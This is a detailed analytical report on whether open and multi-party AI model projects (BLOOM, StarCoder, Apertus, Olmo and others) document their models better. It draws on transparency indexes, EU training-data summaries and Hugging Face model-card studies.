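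| Aya | Unknown | Over 3,000 people | Unknown | Cohere for AI set the structure and deadlines; contributors could take leading roles |
| OpenGPT-X | 10 organisations | 10 organisations | One partner handled evaluation | Partners, under joint agreements |

BigScience and BigCode partly reach the top step because working groups could settle many questions themselves. Many people help collect and rate data for SpeakLeash, but its founders kept control of training. OpenGPT-X involves far fewer parties than BigScience, but its partners have a more secure say in decisions because the agreements define their roles.

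The sources don't report how many outsiders voted on any project's data, licence or release. That number would be the most direct test of the participation claim. For BigScience, researchers could still recover part of it from the project's GitHub discussions, which show who proposed, objected to and approved changes.

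## What the collaborative projects documented

BigScience and BigCode both published much more than a model card. Their documents are useful mainly because readers can check many of the claims against the released data or against other figures in the same document. Some of these checks reveal mistakes.

### BLOOM's training data

*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes the 1.61 terabytes of text that BigScience used for training. The text came from 498 datasets, and a table lists the amount in each human language, so readers can see how unevenly the languages are represented. English makes up about 30 per cent of the data, nearly three million times as much as the 170 kilobytes in Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia.

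The same table lists 236 megabytes of Swahili, which would contain tens of millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). But Le Scao and colleagues link BLOOM's very poor translation between Swahili and Yoruba to a shortage of training text, which they put at under 50,000 tokens for each language. At least one of the Swahili figures must be wrong.

The paper also explains how people chose the text. Volunteers identified 252 sources, and fluent speakers set the filters for each language. Any three participants fluent in another language could add it if they took charge of choosing its sources. The team kept the sources separate until late in the process so it could trace each text to its origin.

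Anyone can read how BigScience assembled its data, but outsiders can download only 223 of the 498 datasets. Licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners prevented the project from distributing the rest, though it invited researchers to apply for access. The project also disclosed that it removed personal information such as social security numbers only from a large web crawl, which supplied 38 per cent of the text and which it considered the riskiest source.

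### BLOOM's charter, model card and licence

The ethical charter commits the project to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. Outsiders can't verify values the way they can verify numbers, but they can judge the project's later decisions against the published charter. Citing the charter, Le Scao and colleagues say they wanted people with local knowledge to choose the data. They also say they added the web crawl partly because the hand-picked sources did not supply enough text for the planned training, so readers can see where the project compromised and why.

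Members of several working groups wrote the BLOOM model card together, discussing each section as they went. It lists uses to avoid as well as intended ones, so outsiders can judge whether someone has applied BLOOM to an unsuitable task. The documentation was incomplete in at least one respect, because BigScience marked a fuller list of contributing organisations as "forthcoming" on the card for a smaller BLOOM model.

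The licence contains 13 restrictions on use, which the project based on the model card and the charter. For example, people who publish BLOOM's output must make clear that a machine wrote it (Dingemanse, 2024). A company's lawyers can check a planned use against these terms. But BigScience cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so the licence does not show whether anyone follows it.

### BLOOM's carbon and bias figures

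Le Scao and colleagues estimate that training BLOOM produced about 81 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Powering the training run accounts for 25 tonnes, idle equipment for 45 and manufacturing the hardware for 11. Readers can check the 25-tonne figure by multiplying the electricity used, 433 megawatt-hours, by the 57 grams that the French grid emits per kilowatt-hour.

The breakdown matters when comparing models. Meta's OPT, a model of similar size, emitted 70 tonnes in its training run alone, compared with 25 for BLOOM. Comparing OPT's 70 with BLOOM's total of 81 would wrongly suggest that BLOOM emitted more. BLOOM's final run caused only about 37 per cent of the emissions from all the project's computing, because the team had trained and tested many models along the way.

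The bias evaluation is harder to interpret. The team used 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ only in the social group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive", and prompted BLOOM to pick the more likely or realistic sentence in each pair. It picked the stereotyped sentence 49.8 per cent of the time in English and 50.6 per cent in French. Le Scao and colleagues write that a score close to 50 per cent suggests an overall absence of bias.

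However, a model that did not understand the question would also score about 50 per cent. BLOOM may not have understood it, because its average results were close to chance on several other English tasks with similar instructions. The team tested only two of BLOOM's 46 languages and acknowledged that the sentence pairs were designed for a different type of model. Stanford University researchers, who ran a broader set of English tests called HELM, rated BLOOM average for bias, slightly more toxic than average and among the best for fairness. BigScience published its prompts, so others can repeat the test or try a better one.

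### How BLOOM compares with GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 and kept closed, is nearly the same size as BLOOM. In its paper, OpenAI named five sources of training text and gave the share of each, but identified two only as "Books1" and "Books2". OpenAI also published a short model card and tested GPT-3 for gender, racial and religious bias in English. OpenAI had a company charter but not one for this project. Customers used the model under OpenAI's terms of service, which the company could enforce by cutting off their access.

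GPT-3 therefore had some version of most of BLOOM's documents. The larger difference was how much outsiders could verify. They could search much of BLOOM's training data for a passage the model had repeated, but OpenAI did not release GPT-3's dataset. The usual estimate of GPT-3's emissions, 552 tonnes, comes from a separate 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues, although Le Scao and colleagues give the figure as 502. Outsiders could still test how GPT-3 behaved, and the Stanford researchers found the two models about equally accurate in English. GPT-3 was two years older, so part of the difference may reflect changing habits in the field.

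### BigCode's governance card

BigCode's governance card records how the project made decisions, what it cost and how it handled other people's code. It includes both the project's carbon estimates and the inputs to them. Readers can reproduce the published 16.7 tonnes for StarCoderBase, the model from which BigCode made StarCoder, by multiplying the hours of computing by the power used, the carbon intensity of the electricity and a factor of 1.2 for running the data centre.

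The same check fails for SantaCoder, a smaller model that BigCode trained first. Hughes and colleagues describe the same calculation, but their answer of 124 kilograms leaves out the factor of 1.2 and should be about 149 kilograms. The mistake is trivial, but outsiders could not have found it if the project had published only the total.

BigCode released its dataset, The Stack, on 27 October 2022. Nineteen days later it launched "Am I in The Stack", a tool that let programmers check for themselves whether the dataset included their code and ask BigCode to remove it. The project removed the first batch of code from a new version on 1 December. For the version behind StarCoder, it honoured requests received by February 2023. Each file also comes with a record of its origin, so anyone can trace it to its source project and licence.

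Programmers could not fully verify that their code had been removed, since other people had already downloaded earlier versions. The terms of use require those people to switch to the newest version, but the project relies largely on their cooperation. The project's stewards also keep the original 102-terabyte collection, partly to trace where code came from.

BigCode documented its handling of personal data in similar detail. The crowd workers who labelled private information received $39,000 in total, about $28 each. In November 2022, before training StarCoder, BigCode described how it planned to remove such information, so outsiders could comment on the method in time to affect the model.

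### How BigCode compares with Codex

OpenAI trained Codex, the closed model that BigCode set out to match, on code from GitHub. It described Codex in a 2021 paper and sold access to a model called code-cushman-001, but Hughes and colleagues could not establish whether this was the model in the paper. If it was not, the paper's test results and warnings may not have applied to the model customers used. OpenAI did not release the training data, so programmers had no equivalent way to look up their own code or see what personal information remained in the data.

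Codex compares better on risk analysis. One of BigCode's three main concerns was that code models can suggest insecure code or help people write malware. On this point, Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study that Khlaaf and colleagues carried out at OpenAI. OpenAI, a closed developer, had therefore helped identify the hazards that BigCode then tried to address.

### What recent fully open models publish

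Olmo 3, Apertus and SmolLM3 are useful to compare because all three are fully open, but only Apertus is multi-party. Ai2 developed Olmo 3 alone, and Hugging Face developed SmolLM3 alone. The European Open Source AI Index, a database maintained by researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, lists the evidence for each model item by item.

Ai2 publishes Olmo 3's data for every stage of training, along with the code, weights, datasheets and a long technical paper. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry says the paper goes into "impressive detail". But it also credits Olmo 3 with some documents older than the model, including a 2024 paper as evidence for its architecture. This is reasonable if little has changed between versions, but readers have to work out which details still apply.

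The Swiss AI Initiative publishes similar materials for Apertus, as well as lists of websites that block AI crawlers. Website owners can use these lists to check whether the project recognised their objection. In a training-data summary for Apertus 1.5, which came out in July 2026, the Swiss AI Initiative (2026) says it also applied such objections to text collected before the owner objected.

Hugging Face documented SmolLM3 in a blog post instead of a formal paper. The European Open Source AI Index accepts the post as equivalent to a preprint because it contains the expected technical details. Hugging Face also provides datasheets and the exact training settings. Ai2 and Hugging Face each published this much without a large collaboration, which counts against the idea that thorough documentation comes from involving many parties.

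### The European Open Source AI Index

The index had 12 items in August 2026. Five cover the availability of the training code and of the data and weights for both the base model and the version people use. Six cover documentation: the code documentation, hardware architecture, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card and datasheet. The last item is the licence. In the founders' original scheme, a model earned one point for each open item, half a point for each partly open one and nothing for a closed one, and its total determined its rank.

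Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who founded the index, argue that openness is a matter of degree and has several components, so a single label such as "open source" conceals too much. The index lists more than 120 models. These are the ranks of the leading ones on four dates:

| Model | Developer | June 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | One university school | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
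| Apertus | Three public institutions | Not released | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Olmo | Ai2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face | 11 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further to follow instructions, dates from 2022, yet its rank in the European Open Source AI Index changed three times. In early 2026 the index dropped its items on packaged software and access through a programming interface. According to the index's *BLOOMZ* entry, the model had no package and its interface was out of service, so the change probably explains its rise from fourth to second. Apertus climbed after April 2026, when the Swiss AI Initiative announced that a leading conference had accepted the model's technical report, which may have earned it the point for a peer-reviewed paper. Small differences in rank are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the documents.

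Larger differences are more informative, and they do not consistently favour collaborations. Teuken, which ten German organisations built together, ranked 23rd in August 2026. SpeakLeash's Bielik ranked 85th, behind two models from a single company, DeepSeek.

### When documentation is part of the definition

Half of the items in this index give credit for documentation, so good documentation makes a model rank as more open. Using the index to show that more open models have better documentation is therefore partly circular.

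Other definitions have the same problem. As InfoQ (2024) reported, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Every model that meets the definition therefore has good data documentation, but this does not show that openness caused the good documentation.

Some scales assess different aspects of openness separately. Kalra (2025), in *Weighting Openness Criteria Across Different AI Domains*, describes the Model Openness Framework, which distinguishes how much a developer releases from how permissive the licences are. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* scores a model's availability separately from its transparency about data and methods. Readers can use separate scores to check whether the models that are easiest to obtain are also the best explained.

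The European index can support a similar test if openness means only that the weights are available. Documentation can then be measured as a separate outcome, using only items that a developer could satisfy without releasing its model. Five items qualify: the architecture, preprint, peer-reviewed paper, model card and datasheet. The items on data, weights, training code and licences do not qualify, because they require a release. Code documentation is borderline, since there is little reason to publish a guide to code that nobody else can see.

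The table below applies the five items to six models. The entries for StarCoder2, a later BigCode model, come from the European Open Source AI Index's *StarCoder* page. Those for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, come from Dingemanse's guide.

| Model | Multi-party? | Architecture | Preprint or equivalent | Peer-reviewed paper | Model card | Datasheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
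| StarCoder2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Apertus | Yes | Yes | Technical report | Accepted in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Olmo 3 | No | Yes | Yes | On an earlier version | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | No | Yes | Blog post | None found | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 | No | Less detail | Vague about data | None known | Minimal | None |

The three multi-party models score about as well as Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, while Llama 3.1 scores much worse despite its open weights. This comparison is not circular, because the index does not score models on how many organisations built them. But six models are too few to settle the question, and most of them were included because they are known for being open. The index also covers only models that someone has described as open, so it cannot show whether closed models score worse.

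### Grading open and closed developers on the same form

The EU's AI Act allows a fairer comparison because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data using a standard template. Kalra notes that this requirement applies even to open-source models that are exempt from other documentation rules. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assesses these summaries, and Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab publishes the grades. The grades depend on the quality of the summary, so developers don't get a higher grade for releasing a model's weights.

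The AI Accountability Lab scored SmolLM3's summary at 82.5 per cent for transparency and 86.0 per cent for usefulness (*SmolLM3-3B*, 2026), and Apertus's at 54.2 and 61.0 per cent (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). Apertus's Swiss developers said they had used web crawlers but gave almost no details, so the section on scraped data scored 2.4 per cent for transparency. Most of the other sections scored 100 per cent. Apertus is second in the European index and its developers are unusually open with their data, but they left a large gap in the summary, which is meant for people who may never download a dataset.

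Many developers have published no summary. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that transparency grades were mostly Cs. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that OpenAI and Google gave only very brief descriptions of the data behind GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The graders conclude in their Tech Policy Press article, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, that open-source developers lead on transparency.

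This is better evidence for the benefits of openness than a high rank in an openness index, because open and closed developers had to answer the same questions. It is not fully independent, since Blankvoort also works on the European index and the research had support from Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI. The summaries cover only training data, so an excellent grade would be little evidence that a developer had described its model's risks well.

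## Transparency scores of open and closed developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) also scores open and closed developers on the same questions, but these cover much more than training data, from electricity use to whistleblower protection. Open developers had the higher average score in all three editions, but their lead in the latest one depends on two companies.

### How the index works

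The researchers score each developer on one flagship model. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues used 100 indicators, each worth one point, in three domains:

- **Upstream** (34 indicators) covers what went into the model, including data, labour, computing power and money. A company can earn a point, for example, by naming its five largest sources of licensed data.
- **Model** (30 indicators) covers the model's size and design, its capabilities and risks, and how the company released it.
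- **Downstream** (36 indicators) covers what happens after release, such as which countries people use the model in and how the company enforces its rules.

There are no half points, and a company can sometimes earn a full point by explaining why it cannot answer, for instance by naming the cloud provider that holds its energy-use figures. A high score therefore doesn't always mean that the public has the underlying facts.

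The researchers first ask each company for a report that addresses every indicator. If an important company declines, they search its website, papers and model cards and write the report themselves. Two members of the team then score each indicator independently and discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4 per cent of 1,300 scores, compared with about 85 per cent in the earlier editions. Two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as the team's first round of scoring, would agree about 57 per cent of the time. The criteria are evidently clear enough for two people to apply them similarly, though this does not show that they are the right criteria.

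Each company then sees its scores and can correct them or disclose more. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their answers on about 19 indicators and gained 9.7 points on average, which must have raised the average score from about 31 to 41. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, gained 19 of its 66 points this way. The extra points reflect new information that anyone can read, because the researchers publish the final reports. But a company that replies to the researchers will tend to score higher than one that has equally good documents and does not reply.

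### The open developers' lead since 2023

One extreme score can distort the average of a group with only a few developers. Another method is to pair every open developer with every closed one and count the pairs in which the open developer scores higher. If openness were unrelated to transparency, this would happen in about half of the pairs.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed developers scored | 3 and 7 | 6 and 8 | 5 and 8 |
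| Average score, all developers | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Average score, open developers | 51 | 59 | 50 |
| Average score, closed developers | 31 | 57 | 35 |
| Pairs in which the open developer scored higher | 20 of 21 | 27 of 48 | 24 of 40 |

In the first edition, all three open developers ranked in the top four, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Meta came first with 54, followed by BigScience and Hugging Face with 53 for BLOOMZ. Stability AI scored 47. OpenAI, with 48, was the only closed developer to beat any of them.

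Open developers' lead over closed developers nearly disappeared in 2024. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit the information instead of searching for it themselves. Developers revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the average score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 for the same closed model, and Amazon, also a closed developer, rose from 12 to 41. Closed developers may have had more unpublished information to reveal, so the 2023 gap probably reflected both what the researchers could find online and what companies were willing to disclose.

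In 2024, the median open developer still scored 5.5 points above the median closed one. Open developers did best on training data and the labour behind it, while closed developers did better on risks and on how they enforced their rules. The lowest scorer that year was Adept, a US start-up that had released its model's weights, with 33 points. This contradicts Wan and colleagues' statement that the lowest scorer in every edition was closed.

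### StarCoder's top score in 2024

The highest score in 2024 was 85, for StarCoder, a multi-party project by BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, which the researchers treated as one developer. They earned all 32 upstream points available that year, while Adept earned one. They were also the only developer to earn points for disclosing who created the training data, its copyright and licence status, and the personal information in it. BigCode had working groups and public tools for several of these subjects, so the points reflect work the project had set out to do.

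StarCoder accounts for the open developers' entire lead in average score that year. Without it, their average falls from 59 to 54, below the closed developers' 57.

The index has scored two multi-party projects: BLOOMZ, which came second, and StarCoder, which came first. This is the FMTI's best evidence for the collaboration view. However, Hugging Face helped to run both projects, and both released far more than weights. Their high scores could be due to the number of parties, the commitment to full openness or Hugging Face being unusually forthcoming, and two projects are too few to separate these explanations.

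Some of StarCoder's upstream points also depend on a narrow reading of the question about data workers. Bommasani and colleagues list BigCode among the developers that used no data workers from outside their organisation. They may have left out BigCode's crowd workers because those workers' labels trained the tool that cleaned the dataset, not StarCoder. BigCode's governance card gives more information about the labour behind StarCoder than the score does. The paper discloses that Shayne Longpre, one of the seven researchers, had worked on BigCode-affiliated projects in 2023.

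### Two companies account for the 2025 lead

These are the final scores from the 2025 edition, including those for DeepSeek and Alibaba in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website:

| Open developer | Score | Closed developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Writer | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Anthropic | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Google | 41 |
| Meta | 31 | Amazon | 39 |
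| Alibaba | 26 | OpenAI | 35 |
| | | Mistral | 18 |
| | | Midjourney | 14 |
| | | xAI | 14 |

The paper reports these scores inconsistently. One passage gives scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) and averages for two groups of open developers (82.5 and 25.3) that do not match the final scores. The final scores average 50 for the five open developers and 35 for the eight closed ones.

With five open developers, including or excluding one can move the open average by more than ten points. Without IBM, the average falls to 39. Without IBM and AI21 Labs, it falls to 30, below the closed average. Leaving out only Alibaba raises it to 56.

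Removing high scorers from only one group would be unfair. Without Writer, the closed average also falls to 30, so open and closed developers have the same average once all three high scorers are excluded. IBM's 95 is an achievement and belongs in the comparison, but it is much stronger evidence about IBM than about open developers in general. The median score is lower for open developers, at 32, than for closed ones, at 37.

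In the table, the open developer scores higher in 24 of the 40 pairs, compared with about 20 expected by chance. IBM scores higher than all eight closed developers, and AI21 Labs scores higher than all except Writer. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba each score higher than only Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. If the five "open" labels were assigned to the 13 scores at random, a count of 24 or more would occur about 31 per cent of the time. In 2023, the open developer scored higher in 20 of 21 pairs, a result that would occur by chance under 2 per cent of the time. Without IBM, the current count is 16 of 32.

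The choice of indicators also explains part of the 15-point gap. One point goes to companies that release their weights. Four more cover details of the model, including its size and architecture, which people can largely work out from the released files. Open developers have little reason to keep these details secret. They averaged 3.2 of the four points, while closed developers averaged 0.5. These five indicators account for almost four points of the gap.

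Stanford HAI counts DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba among the most influential open developers, and all three scored below the overall average. A person who picks a well-known open model will therefore likely get one with fairly poor disclosure, even though the average open developer scores well.

### Writer and business customers

Writer kept its weights closed but scored higher than four of the five open developers. It was the only company besides IBM to disclose how much computing power, energy and water it used to train its model. It also put the cost of the model at around $7 million to $8 million, a figure most companies don't disclose.

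Google, by contrast, told the researchers that figures for computing power could help competitors work out its methods, especially if combined with details of the model's design and data. The closed developer Writer has published such figures and stayed in business. Google's concern could still be justified, because a company with more advanced methods may have more to lose.

The 2025 scores differ more by type of customer than by openness. Wan and colleagues classify AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer as companies that sell mainly to businesses. These four average 68, while the other nine average 29. This 39-point gap is more than twice the gap between open and closed developers.

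The open developers' lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs, both in the business group. Within that group, the open companies average 81 and the closed ones, Writer and Amazon, average 56, but each of those averages covers only two companies. Among the nine companies outside the group, the three open developers average 30 and the six closed ones average 28.

The classification is also rather crude. A company counts as business-focused if it offers its model through an API but has no mobile app. A company that earns most of its money from businesses would count as mixed if it also had a mobile chatbot app. Even so, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that business customers ask harder questions.

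### Meta, IBM and AI21 Labs over time

Five companies illustrate how scores changed while a flagship model stayed open or closed, or switched:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 54, open | 60, open | 31, open |
| Writer | Not scored | 56, closed | 72, closed |
| IBM | Not scored | 64, closed | 95, open |
| AI21 Labs | 25, closed | 75, closed | 66, open |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55, open | 18, closed |

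Meta released the weights of its flagship model in every edition, but its transparency score almost halved between 2024 and 2025. Meta's technical report for Llama 2, the model in the first two editions, listed the kinds of behaviour the company tried to prevent, such as help with crime and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report or similar list for Llama 4, the 2025 model. In 2025 it also stopped giving the number of chips it trained on, and gave only their type and total hours of use.

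Stricter indicators probably explain some of Meta's fall but cannot explain all of it, because IBM faced the same indicators and gained 31 points. The gap between the two companies grew from four points in 2024 to 64 a year later. Meta's case is strong evidence for the priority view.

The scores of IBM and Mistral seem to show that developers are more transparent about open models. IBM's score rose when it moved to an open flagship, and Mistral's fell sharply when it moved to a closed one. But AI21 Labs' score fell by nine points when it moved from a closed flagship to an open one, Jamba. It had disclosed the amount of text, computing power and energy used to train the closed model, but disclosed none of these for Jamba.

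IBM and AI21 Labs, the two companies responsible for the open developers' lead in 2025, also scored above average in 2024, before their flagship models were open. This is consistent with a selection effect. None of these score changes isolates the effect of releasing weights, because the companies' models and the indicators changed at the same time.

### Comparing scores across editions

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers changed most of the indicators and raised the standard for earning a point. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones and nine are unchanged. In the earlier editions, the researchers usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, and a company could earn a point for a description as vague as saying that its model could generate text. It now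 has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

Some of the decline was real. Seven of the nine companies that appeared in both editions scored lower in 2025, and some stopped answering questions they had answered before. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. These changes affect comparisons between years more than comparisons between open and closed developers in the same year, because those developers all faced the same indicators.

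Companies also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the researchers contacted (74 per cent) submitted reports. In 2025, seven of 23 did (30 per cent): IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta (Stanford CRFM, 2025). The researchers wrote the reports for the other six companies in the table and left out ten that they had contacted, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple. One company replied that its team was too busy, and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer.

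The seven companies that submitted reports average 54, while the other six average 25. This is partly because a company can reveal facts that outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general.

Searches by outsiders miss information as well. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent look for information on the six companies, and it found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The humans found material that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers combined both sets of findings, which reduced the gaps but may not have eliminated them.

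Open developers score higher than closed ones both among companies that submitted reports (64 to 47) and among those that did not (29 to 23). The two groups also submitted reports at similar rates, three of five open developers and four of eight closed ones, so the difference in reporting does not explain the open developers' lead. It does make comparisons between individual companies less reliable. For example, DeepSeek's 32 and Meta's 31 are nearly equal, but Meta wrote its own report and DeepSeek did not.

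The Stanford centres that host the index have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies it scores, and Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that the partnerships did not influence the results and that they finalised the scores before Klyman's move. They publish each company's report, so readers can check whether IBM's answers merit 95 points.

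### The missing multi-party projects

Wan and colleagues excluded non-profit and academic developers from the 2025 edition because such developers' practices differ from those of businesses. This is sensible for a study of corporate behaviour, but it leaves out Ai2 and the Swiss AI Initiative, whose models are among the best documented. Each of the 13 scores belongs to a single company, so the 2025 edition provides almost no direct evidence on whether multi-party projects disclose more. BLOOMZ and StarCoder are still the only such projects the index has scored, both on the old indicators.

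The 2025 edition appeared to be the latest as of early December 2026. Wan and colleagues published their paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, but this was not a new round of scoring. The scores describe the models that companies considered their flagships in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, so they are a poor guide to what those companies disclose now.

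The researchers expect the next edition to show more transparency about training data, because the EU now requires a public summary of that data and they designed the 2025 indicators to match the EU's template. If they also included non-companies again, they could score Apertus and Olmo on the same questions as IBM and Writer. Readers could then compare Apertus, a multi-party project, with Olmo, which comes from a non-profit institute working alone, and with companies that keep their weights closed.

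## Risk documentation on Hugging Face

The transparency index scores about a dozen companies at a time. Hugging Face hosts nearly three million models, mostly from individuals, and very few have written risk documentation. Larger teams document risks more often, which is the closest thing to evidence that collaboration helps. However, the available data count the people on an account, not the organisations that built a model.

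### How many models document their risks

Chakraborti and colleagues examined the 700,072 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024. They excluded those with private files and those that people could not readily use, which left 456,545. A program scanned each model card for sections on evaluation, on risks and limitations, and on carbon emissions. It found an evaluation section for 15.9 per cent of the models, a risks section for 2.2 per cent (about 10,000) and an emissions section for 0.7 per cent. Only about 0.1 per cent had all three.

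Far more models have a heading for risks than a description of them. The preprint of *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) reports that 21.6 per cent of the models had a risk heading. Some training software automatically creates a model card with these headings and stock text such as "More information needed". Another stock sentence tells users to be aware of the model's risks without naming any. Excluding sections with only stock text reduced the share to 2.2 per cent, which means that about nine in ten of the risk headings had no other text beneath them.

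The program could still miss risks discussed elsewhere in a card, and it accepted any original sentence, however vague. But a separate count gave almost the same result. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 and searched for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, but in 54,448 of these the section had no real content. The remaining 9,668 are 2.1 per cent of all the cards collected.

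Most of those 9,668 cards repeat risk text from other cards. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with distinct risk text, or 0.6 per cent of the total. Copying can be reasonable because a fine-tuned model may keep many of the original's faults, but fine-tuning can also introduce new ones. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic text.

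Rao and colleagues compared their cards with a 2022 collection of 32,111 and found that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17 to 14 per cent. Their figures imply a much steeper fall in the share with real content, from at least 13 per cent to 2 per cent, though the exact starting point is uncertain because the paper gives two different totals for 2022. The number of distinct risk texts rose from 322 to 2,672, so developers were writing more risk documentation, but the number of model cards grew faster. This roughly fits the diffusion view, which predicts a small group of documented models and a rapidly growing number with almost no documentation.

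Developers who describe risks mostly describe ones they can see in a model's output. Rao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract and categorise the risks, and checked samples by hand. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44 per cent of the risks, and technical failures and limitations another 37 per cent. Only 4 per cent concerned deliberate misuse, compared with 22 per cent of the cases in the AI Incident Database, a collection of news reports about harm from AI. News reports are not a representative sample of harm, and many of those cases involved systems that were never on Hugging Face, but the gap is still large.

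### Do developers who test their models also document risks?

Chakraborti and colleagues asked whether developers who report an evaluation are also more likely to document risks. The raw percentages suggest that they are. Across all the usable models, about 4.4 per cent of those with an evaluation also had risk documentation, compared with about 1.8 per cent of those without one.

Those developers might simply have larger teams or more popular models. To allow for this, the researchers ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the others constant. They used 7,092 models that met strict definitions of open source, with public training data and a known size. (The abstract gives 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped.) The outcome was whether the model card documented risks, and the other factors included the model's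 size, age, popularity and subject area, and the type of organisation behind it.

A logistic regression works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If p is the chance that a card documents risks, the formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, and each b is its estimated coefficient. The coefficient for reporting an evaluation was 0.913, so reporting an evaluation is associated with odds about two and a half times as high (e^0.913 ≈ 2.49).

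Chakraborti and colleagues write that models with an evaluation were "149.2% more likely" to document risks, but this figure is the increase in the odds, not in the probability. If a model without an evaluation had a 5 per cent chance of having risk documentation, its odds would be 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 2.49 gives odds of 0.131 for a model with an evaluation, or a chance of about 12 per cent. That chance is about 130 per cent higher, and about 88 out of 100 models with an evaluation would still have no risk documentation.

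The researchers state in their preprint that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. Testing a model could well reveal faults that its developer then documents, but the more likely explanation is that conscientious developers fill in every section of the model card. Cards that reported carbon emissions had almost nine times the odds of including risk documentation, a much stronger association than for evaluation. Yet measuring electricity use does not help anyone find bias in a model.

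Of the 7,092 models, 789 had appeared on a public leaderboard on Hugging Face and so had test results. Developers documented risks for only 8.7 per cent of these models, compared with 7.9 per cent of the full sample. This small difference also suggests that testing a model is not enough to make its developer write about risks.

The 7.9 per cent figure is also relevant to openness, because models with public training data documented risks more than three times as often as usable models in general. This fits the view that more open models tend to be better documented. However, the sample included only models whose pages linked to a dataset on Hugging Face and whose files were in a format that displays the model's size. Developers who take care over these details probably take more care over the rest of the card, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of openness from this selection effect.

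### Larger teams document risks more often

Most models on Hugging Face show no sign of shared work. Individual accounts published 87.6 per cent of the usable models, and 86.3 per cent had received no pull requests, which are proposed changes that the owner can accept or reject. For the rest, the regressions can test whether team size and pull requests are related to risk documentation.

The table below converts the published coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of risk documentation double, and a value of 1 means no difference. For team size, pull requests and accuracy, the value is for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation within the sample.

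| Factor | 7,092 open models | 789 leaderboard models |
|---|---|---|
| Larger team | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| More pull requests | 1.0, no association | 0.8, not statistically significant |
| Evaluation in the model card | 2.5 | Not included |
| Carbon emissions in the model card | 8.8 | 10.7 |
| Company account | 0.8, not statistically significant | 0.2 |
| Higher leaderboard accuracy | Not included | 0.5 |

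Team size is clearly associated with risk documentation in both samples, but the association is modest in the larger one. In that sample, a model with a 5 per cent chance of having risk documentation would have a 6 per cent chance if its team were one standard deviation larger. Among leaderboard models, the same increase would raise the chance from 5 to 13 per cent. The researchers measured team size on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 members to 20 is the same increase as going from 100 to 200.

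The analysis found no clear link between pull requests and risk documentation, and the larger sample makes a strong link unlikely. Its published figures imply that one standard deviation more pull requests changes the odds of risk documentation by at most about 10 per cent in either direction. The leaderboard sample is too small to give as precise an estimate.

Having more colleagues seems to help and receiving changes from outsiders does not, which looks like a mixed result for the collaboration view. But neither measure captures multi-party development very well.

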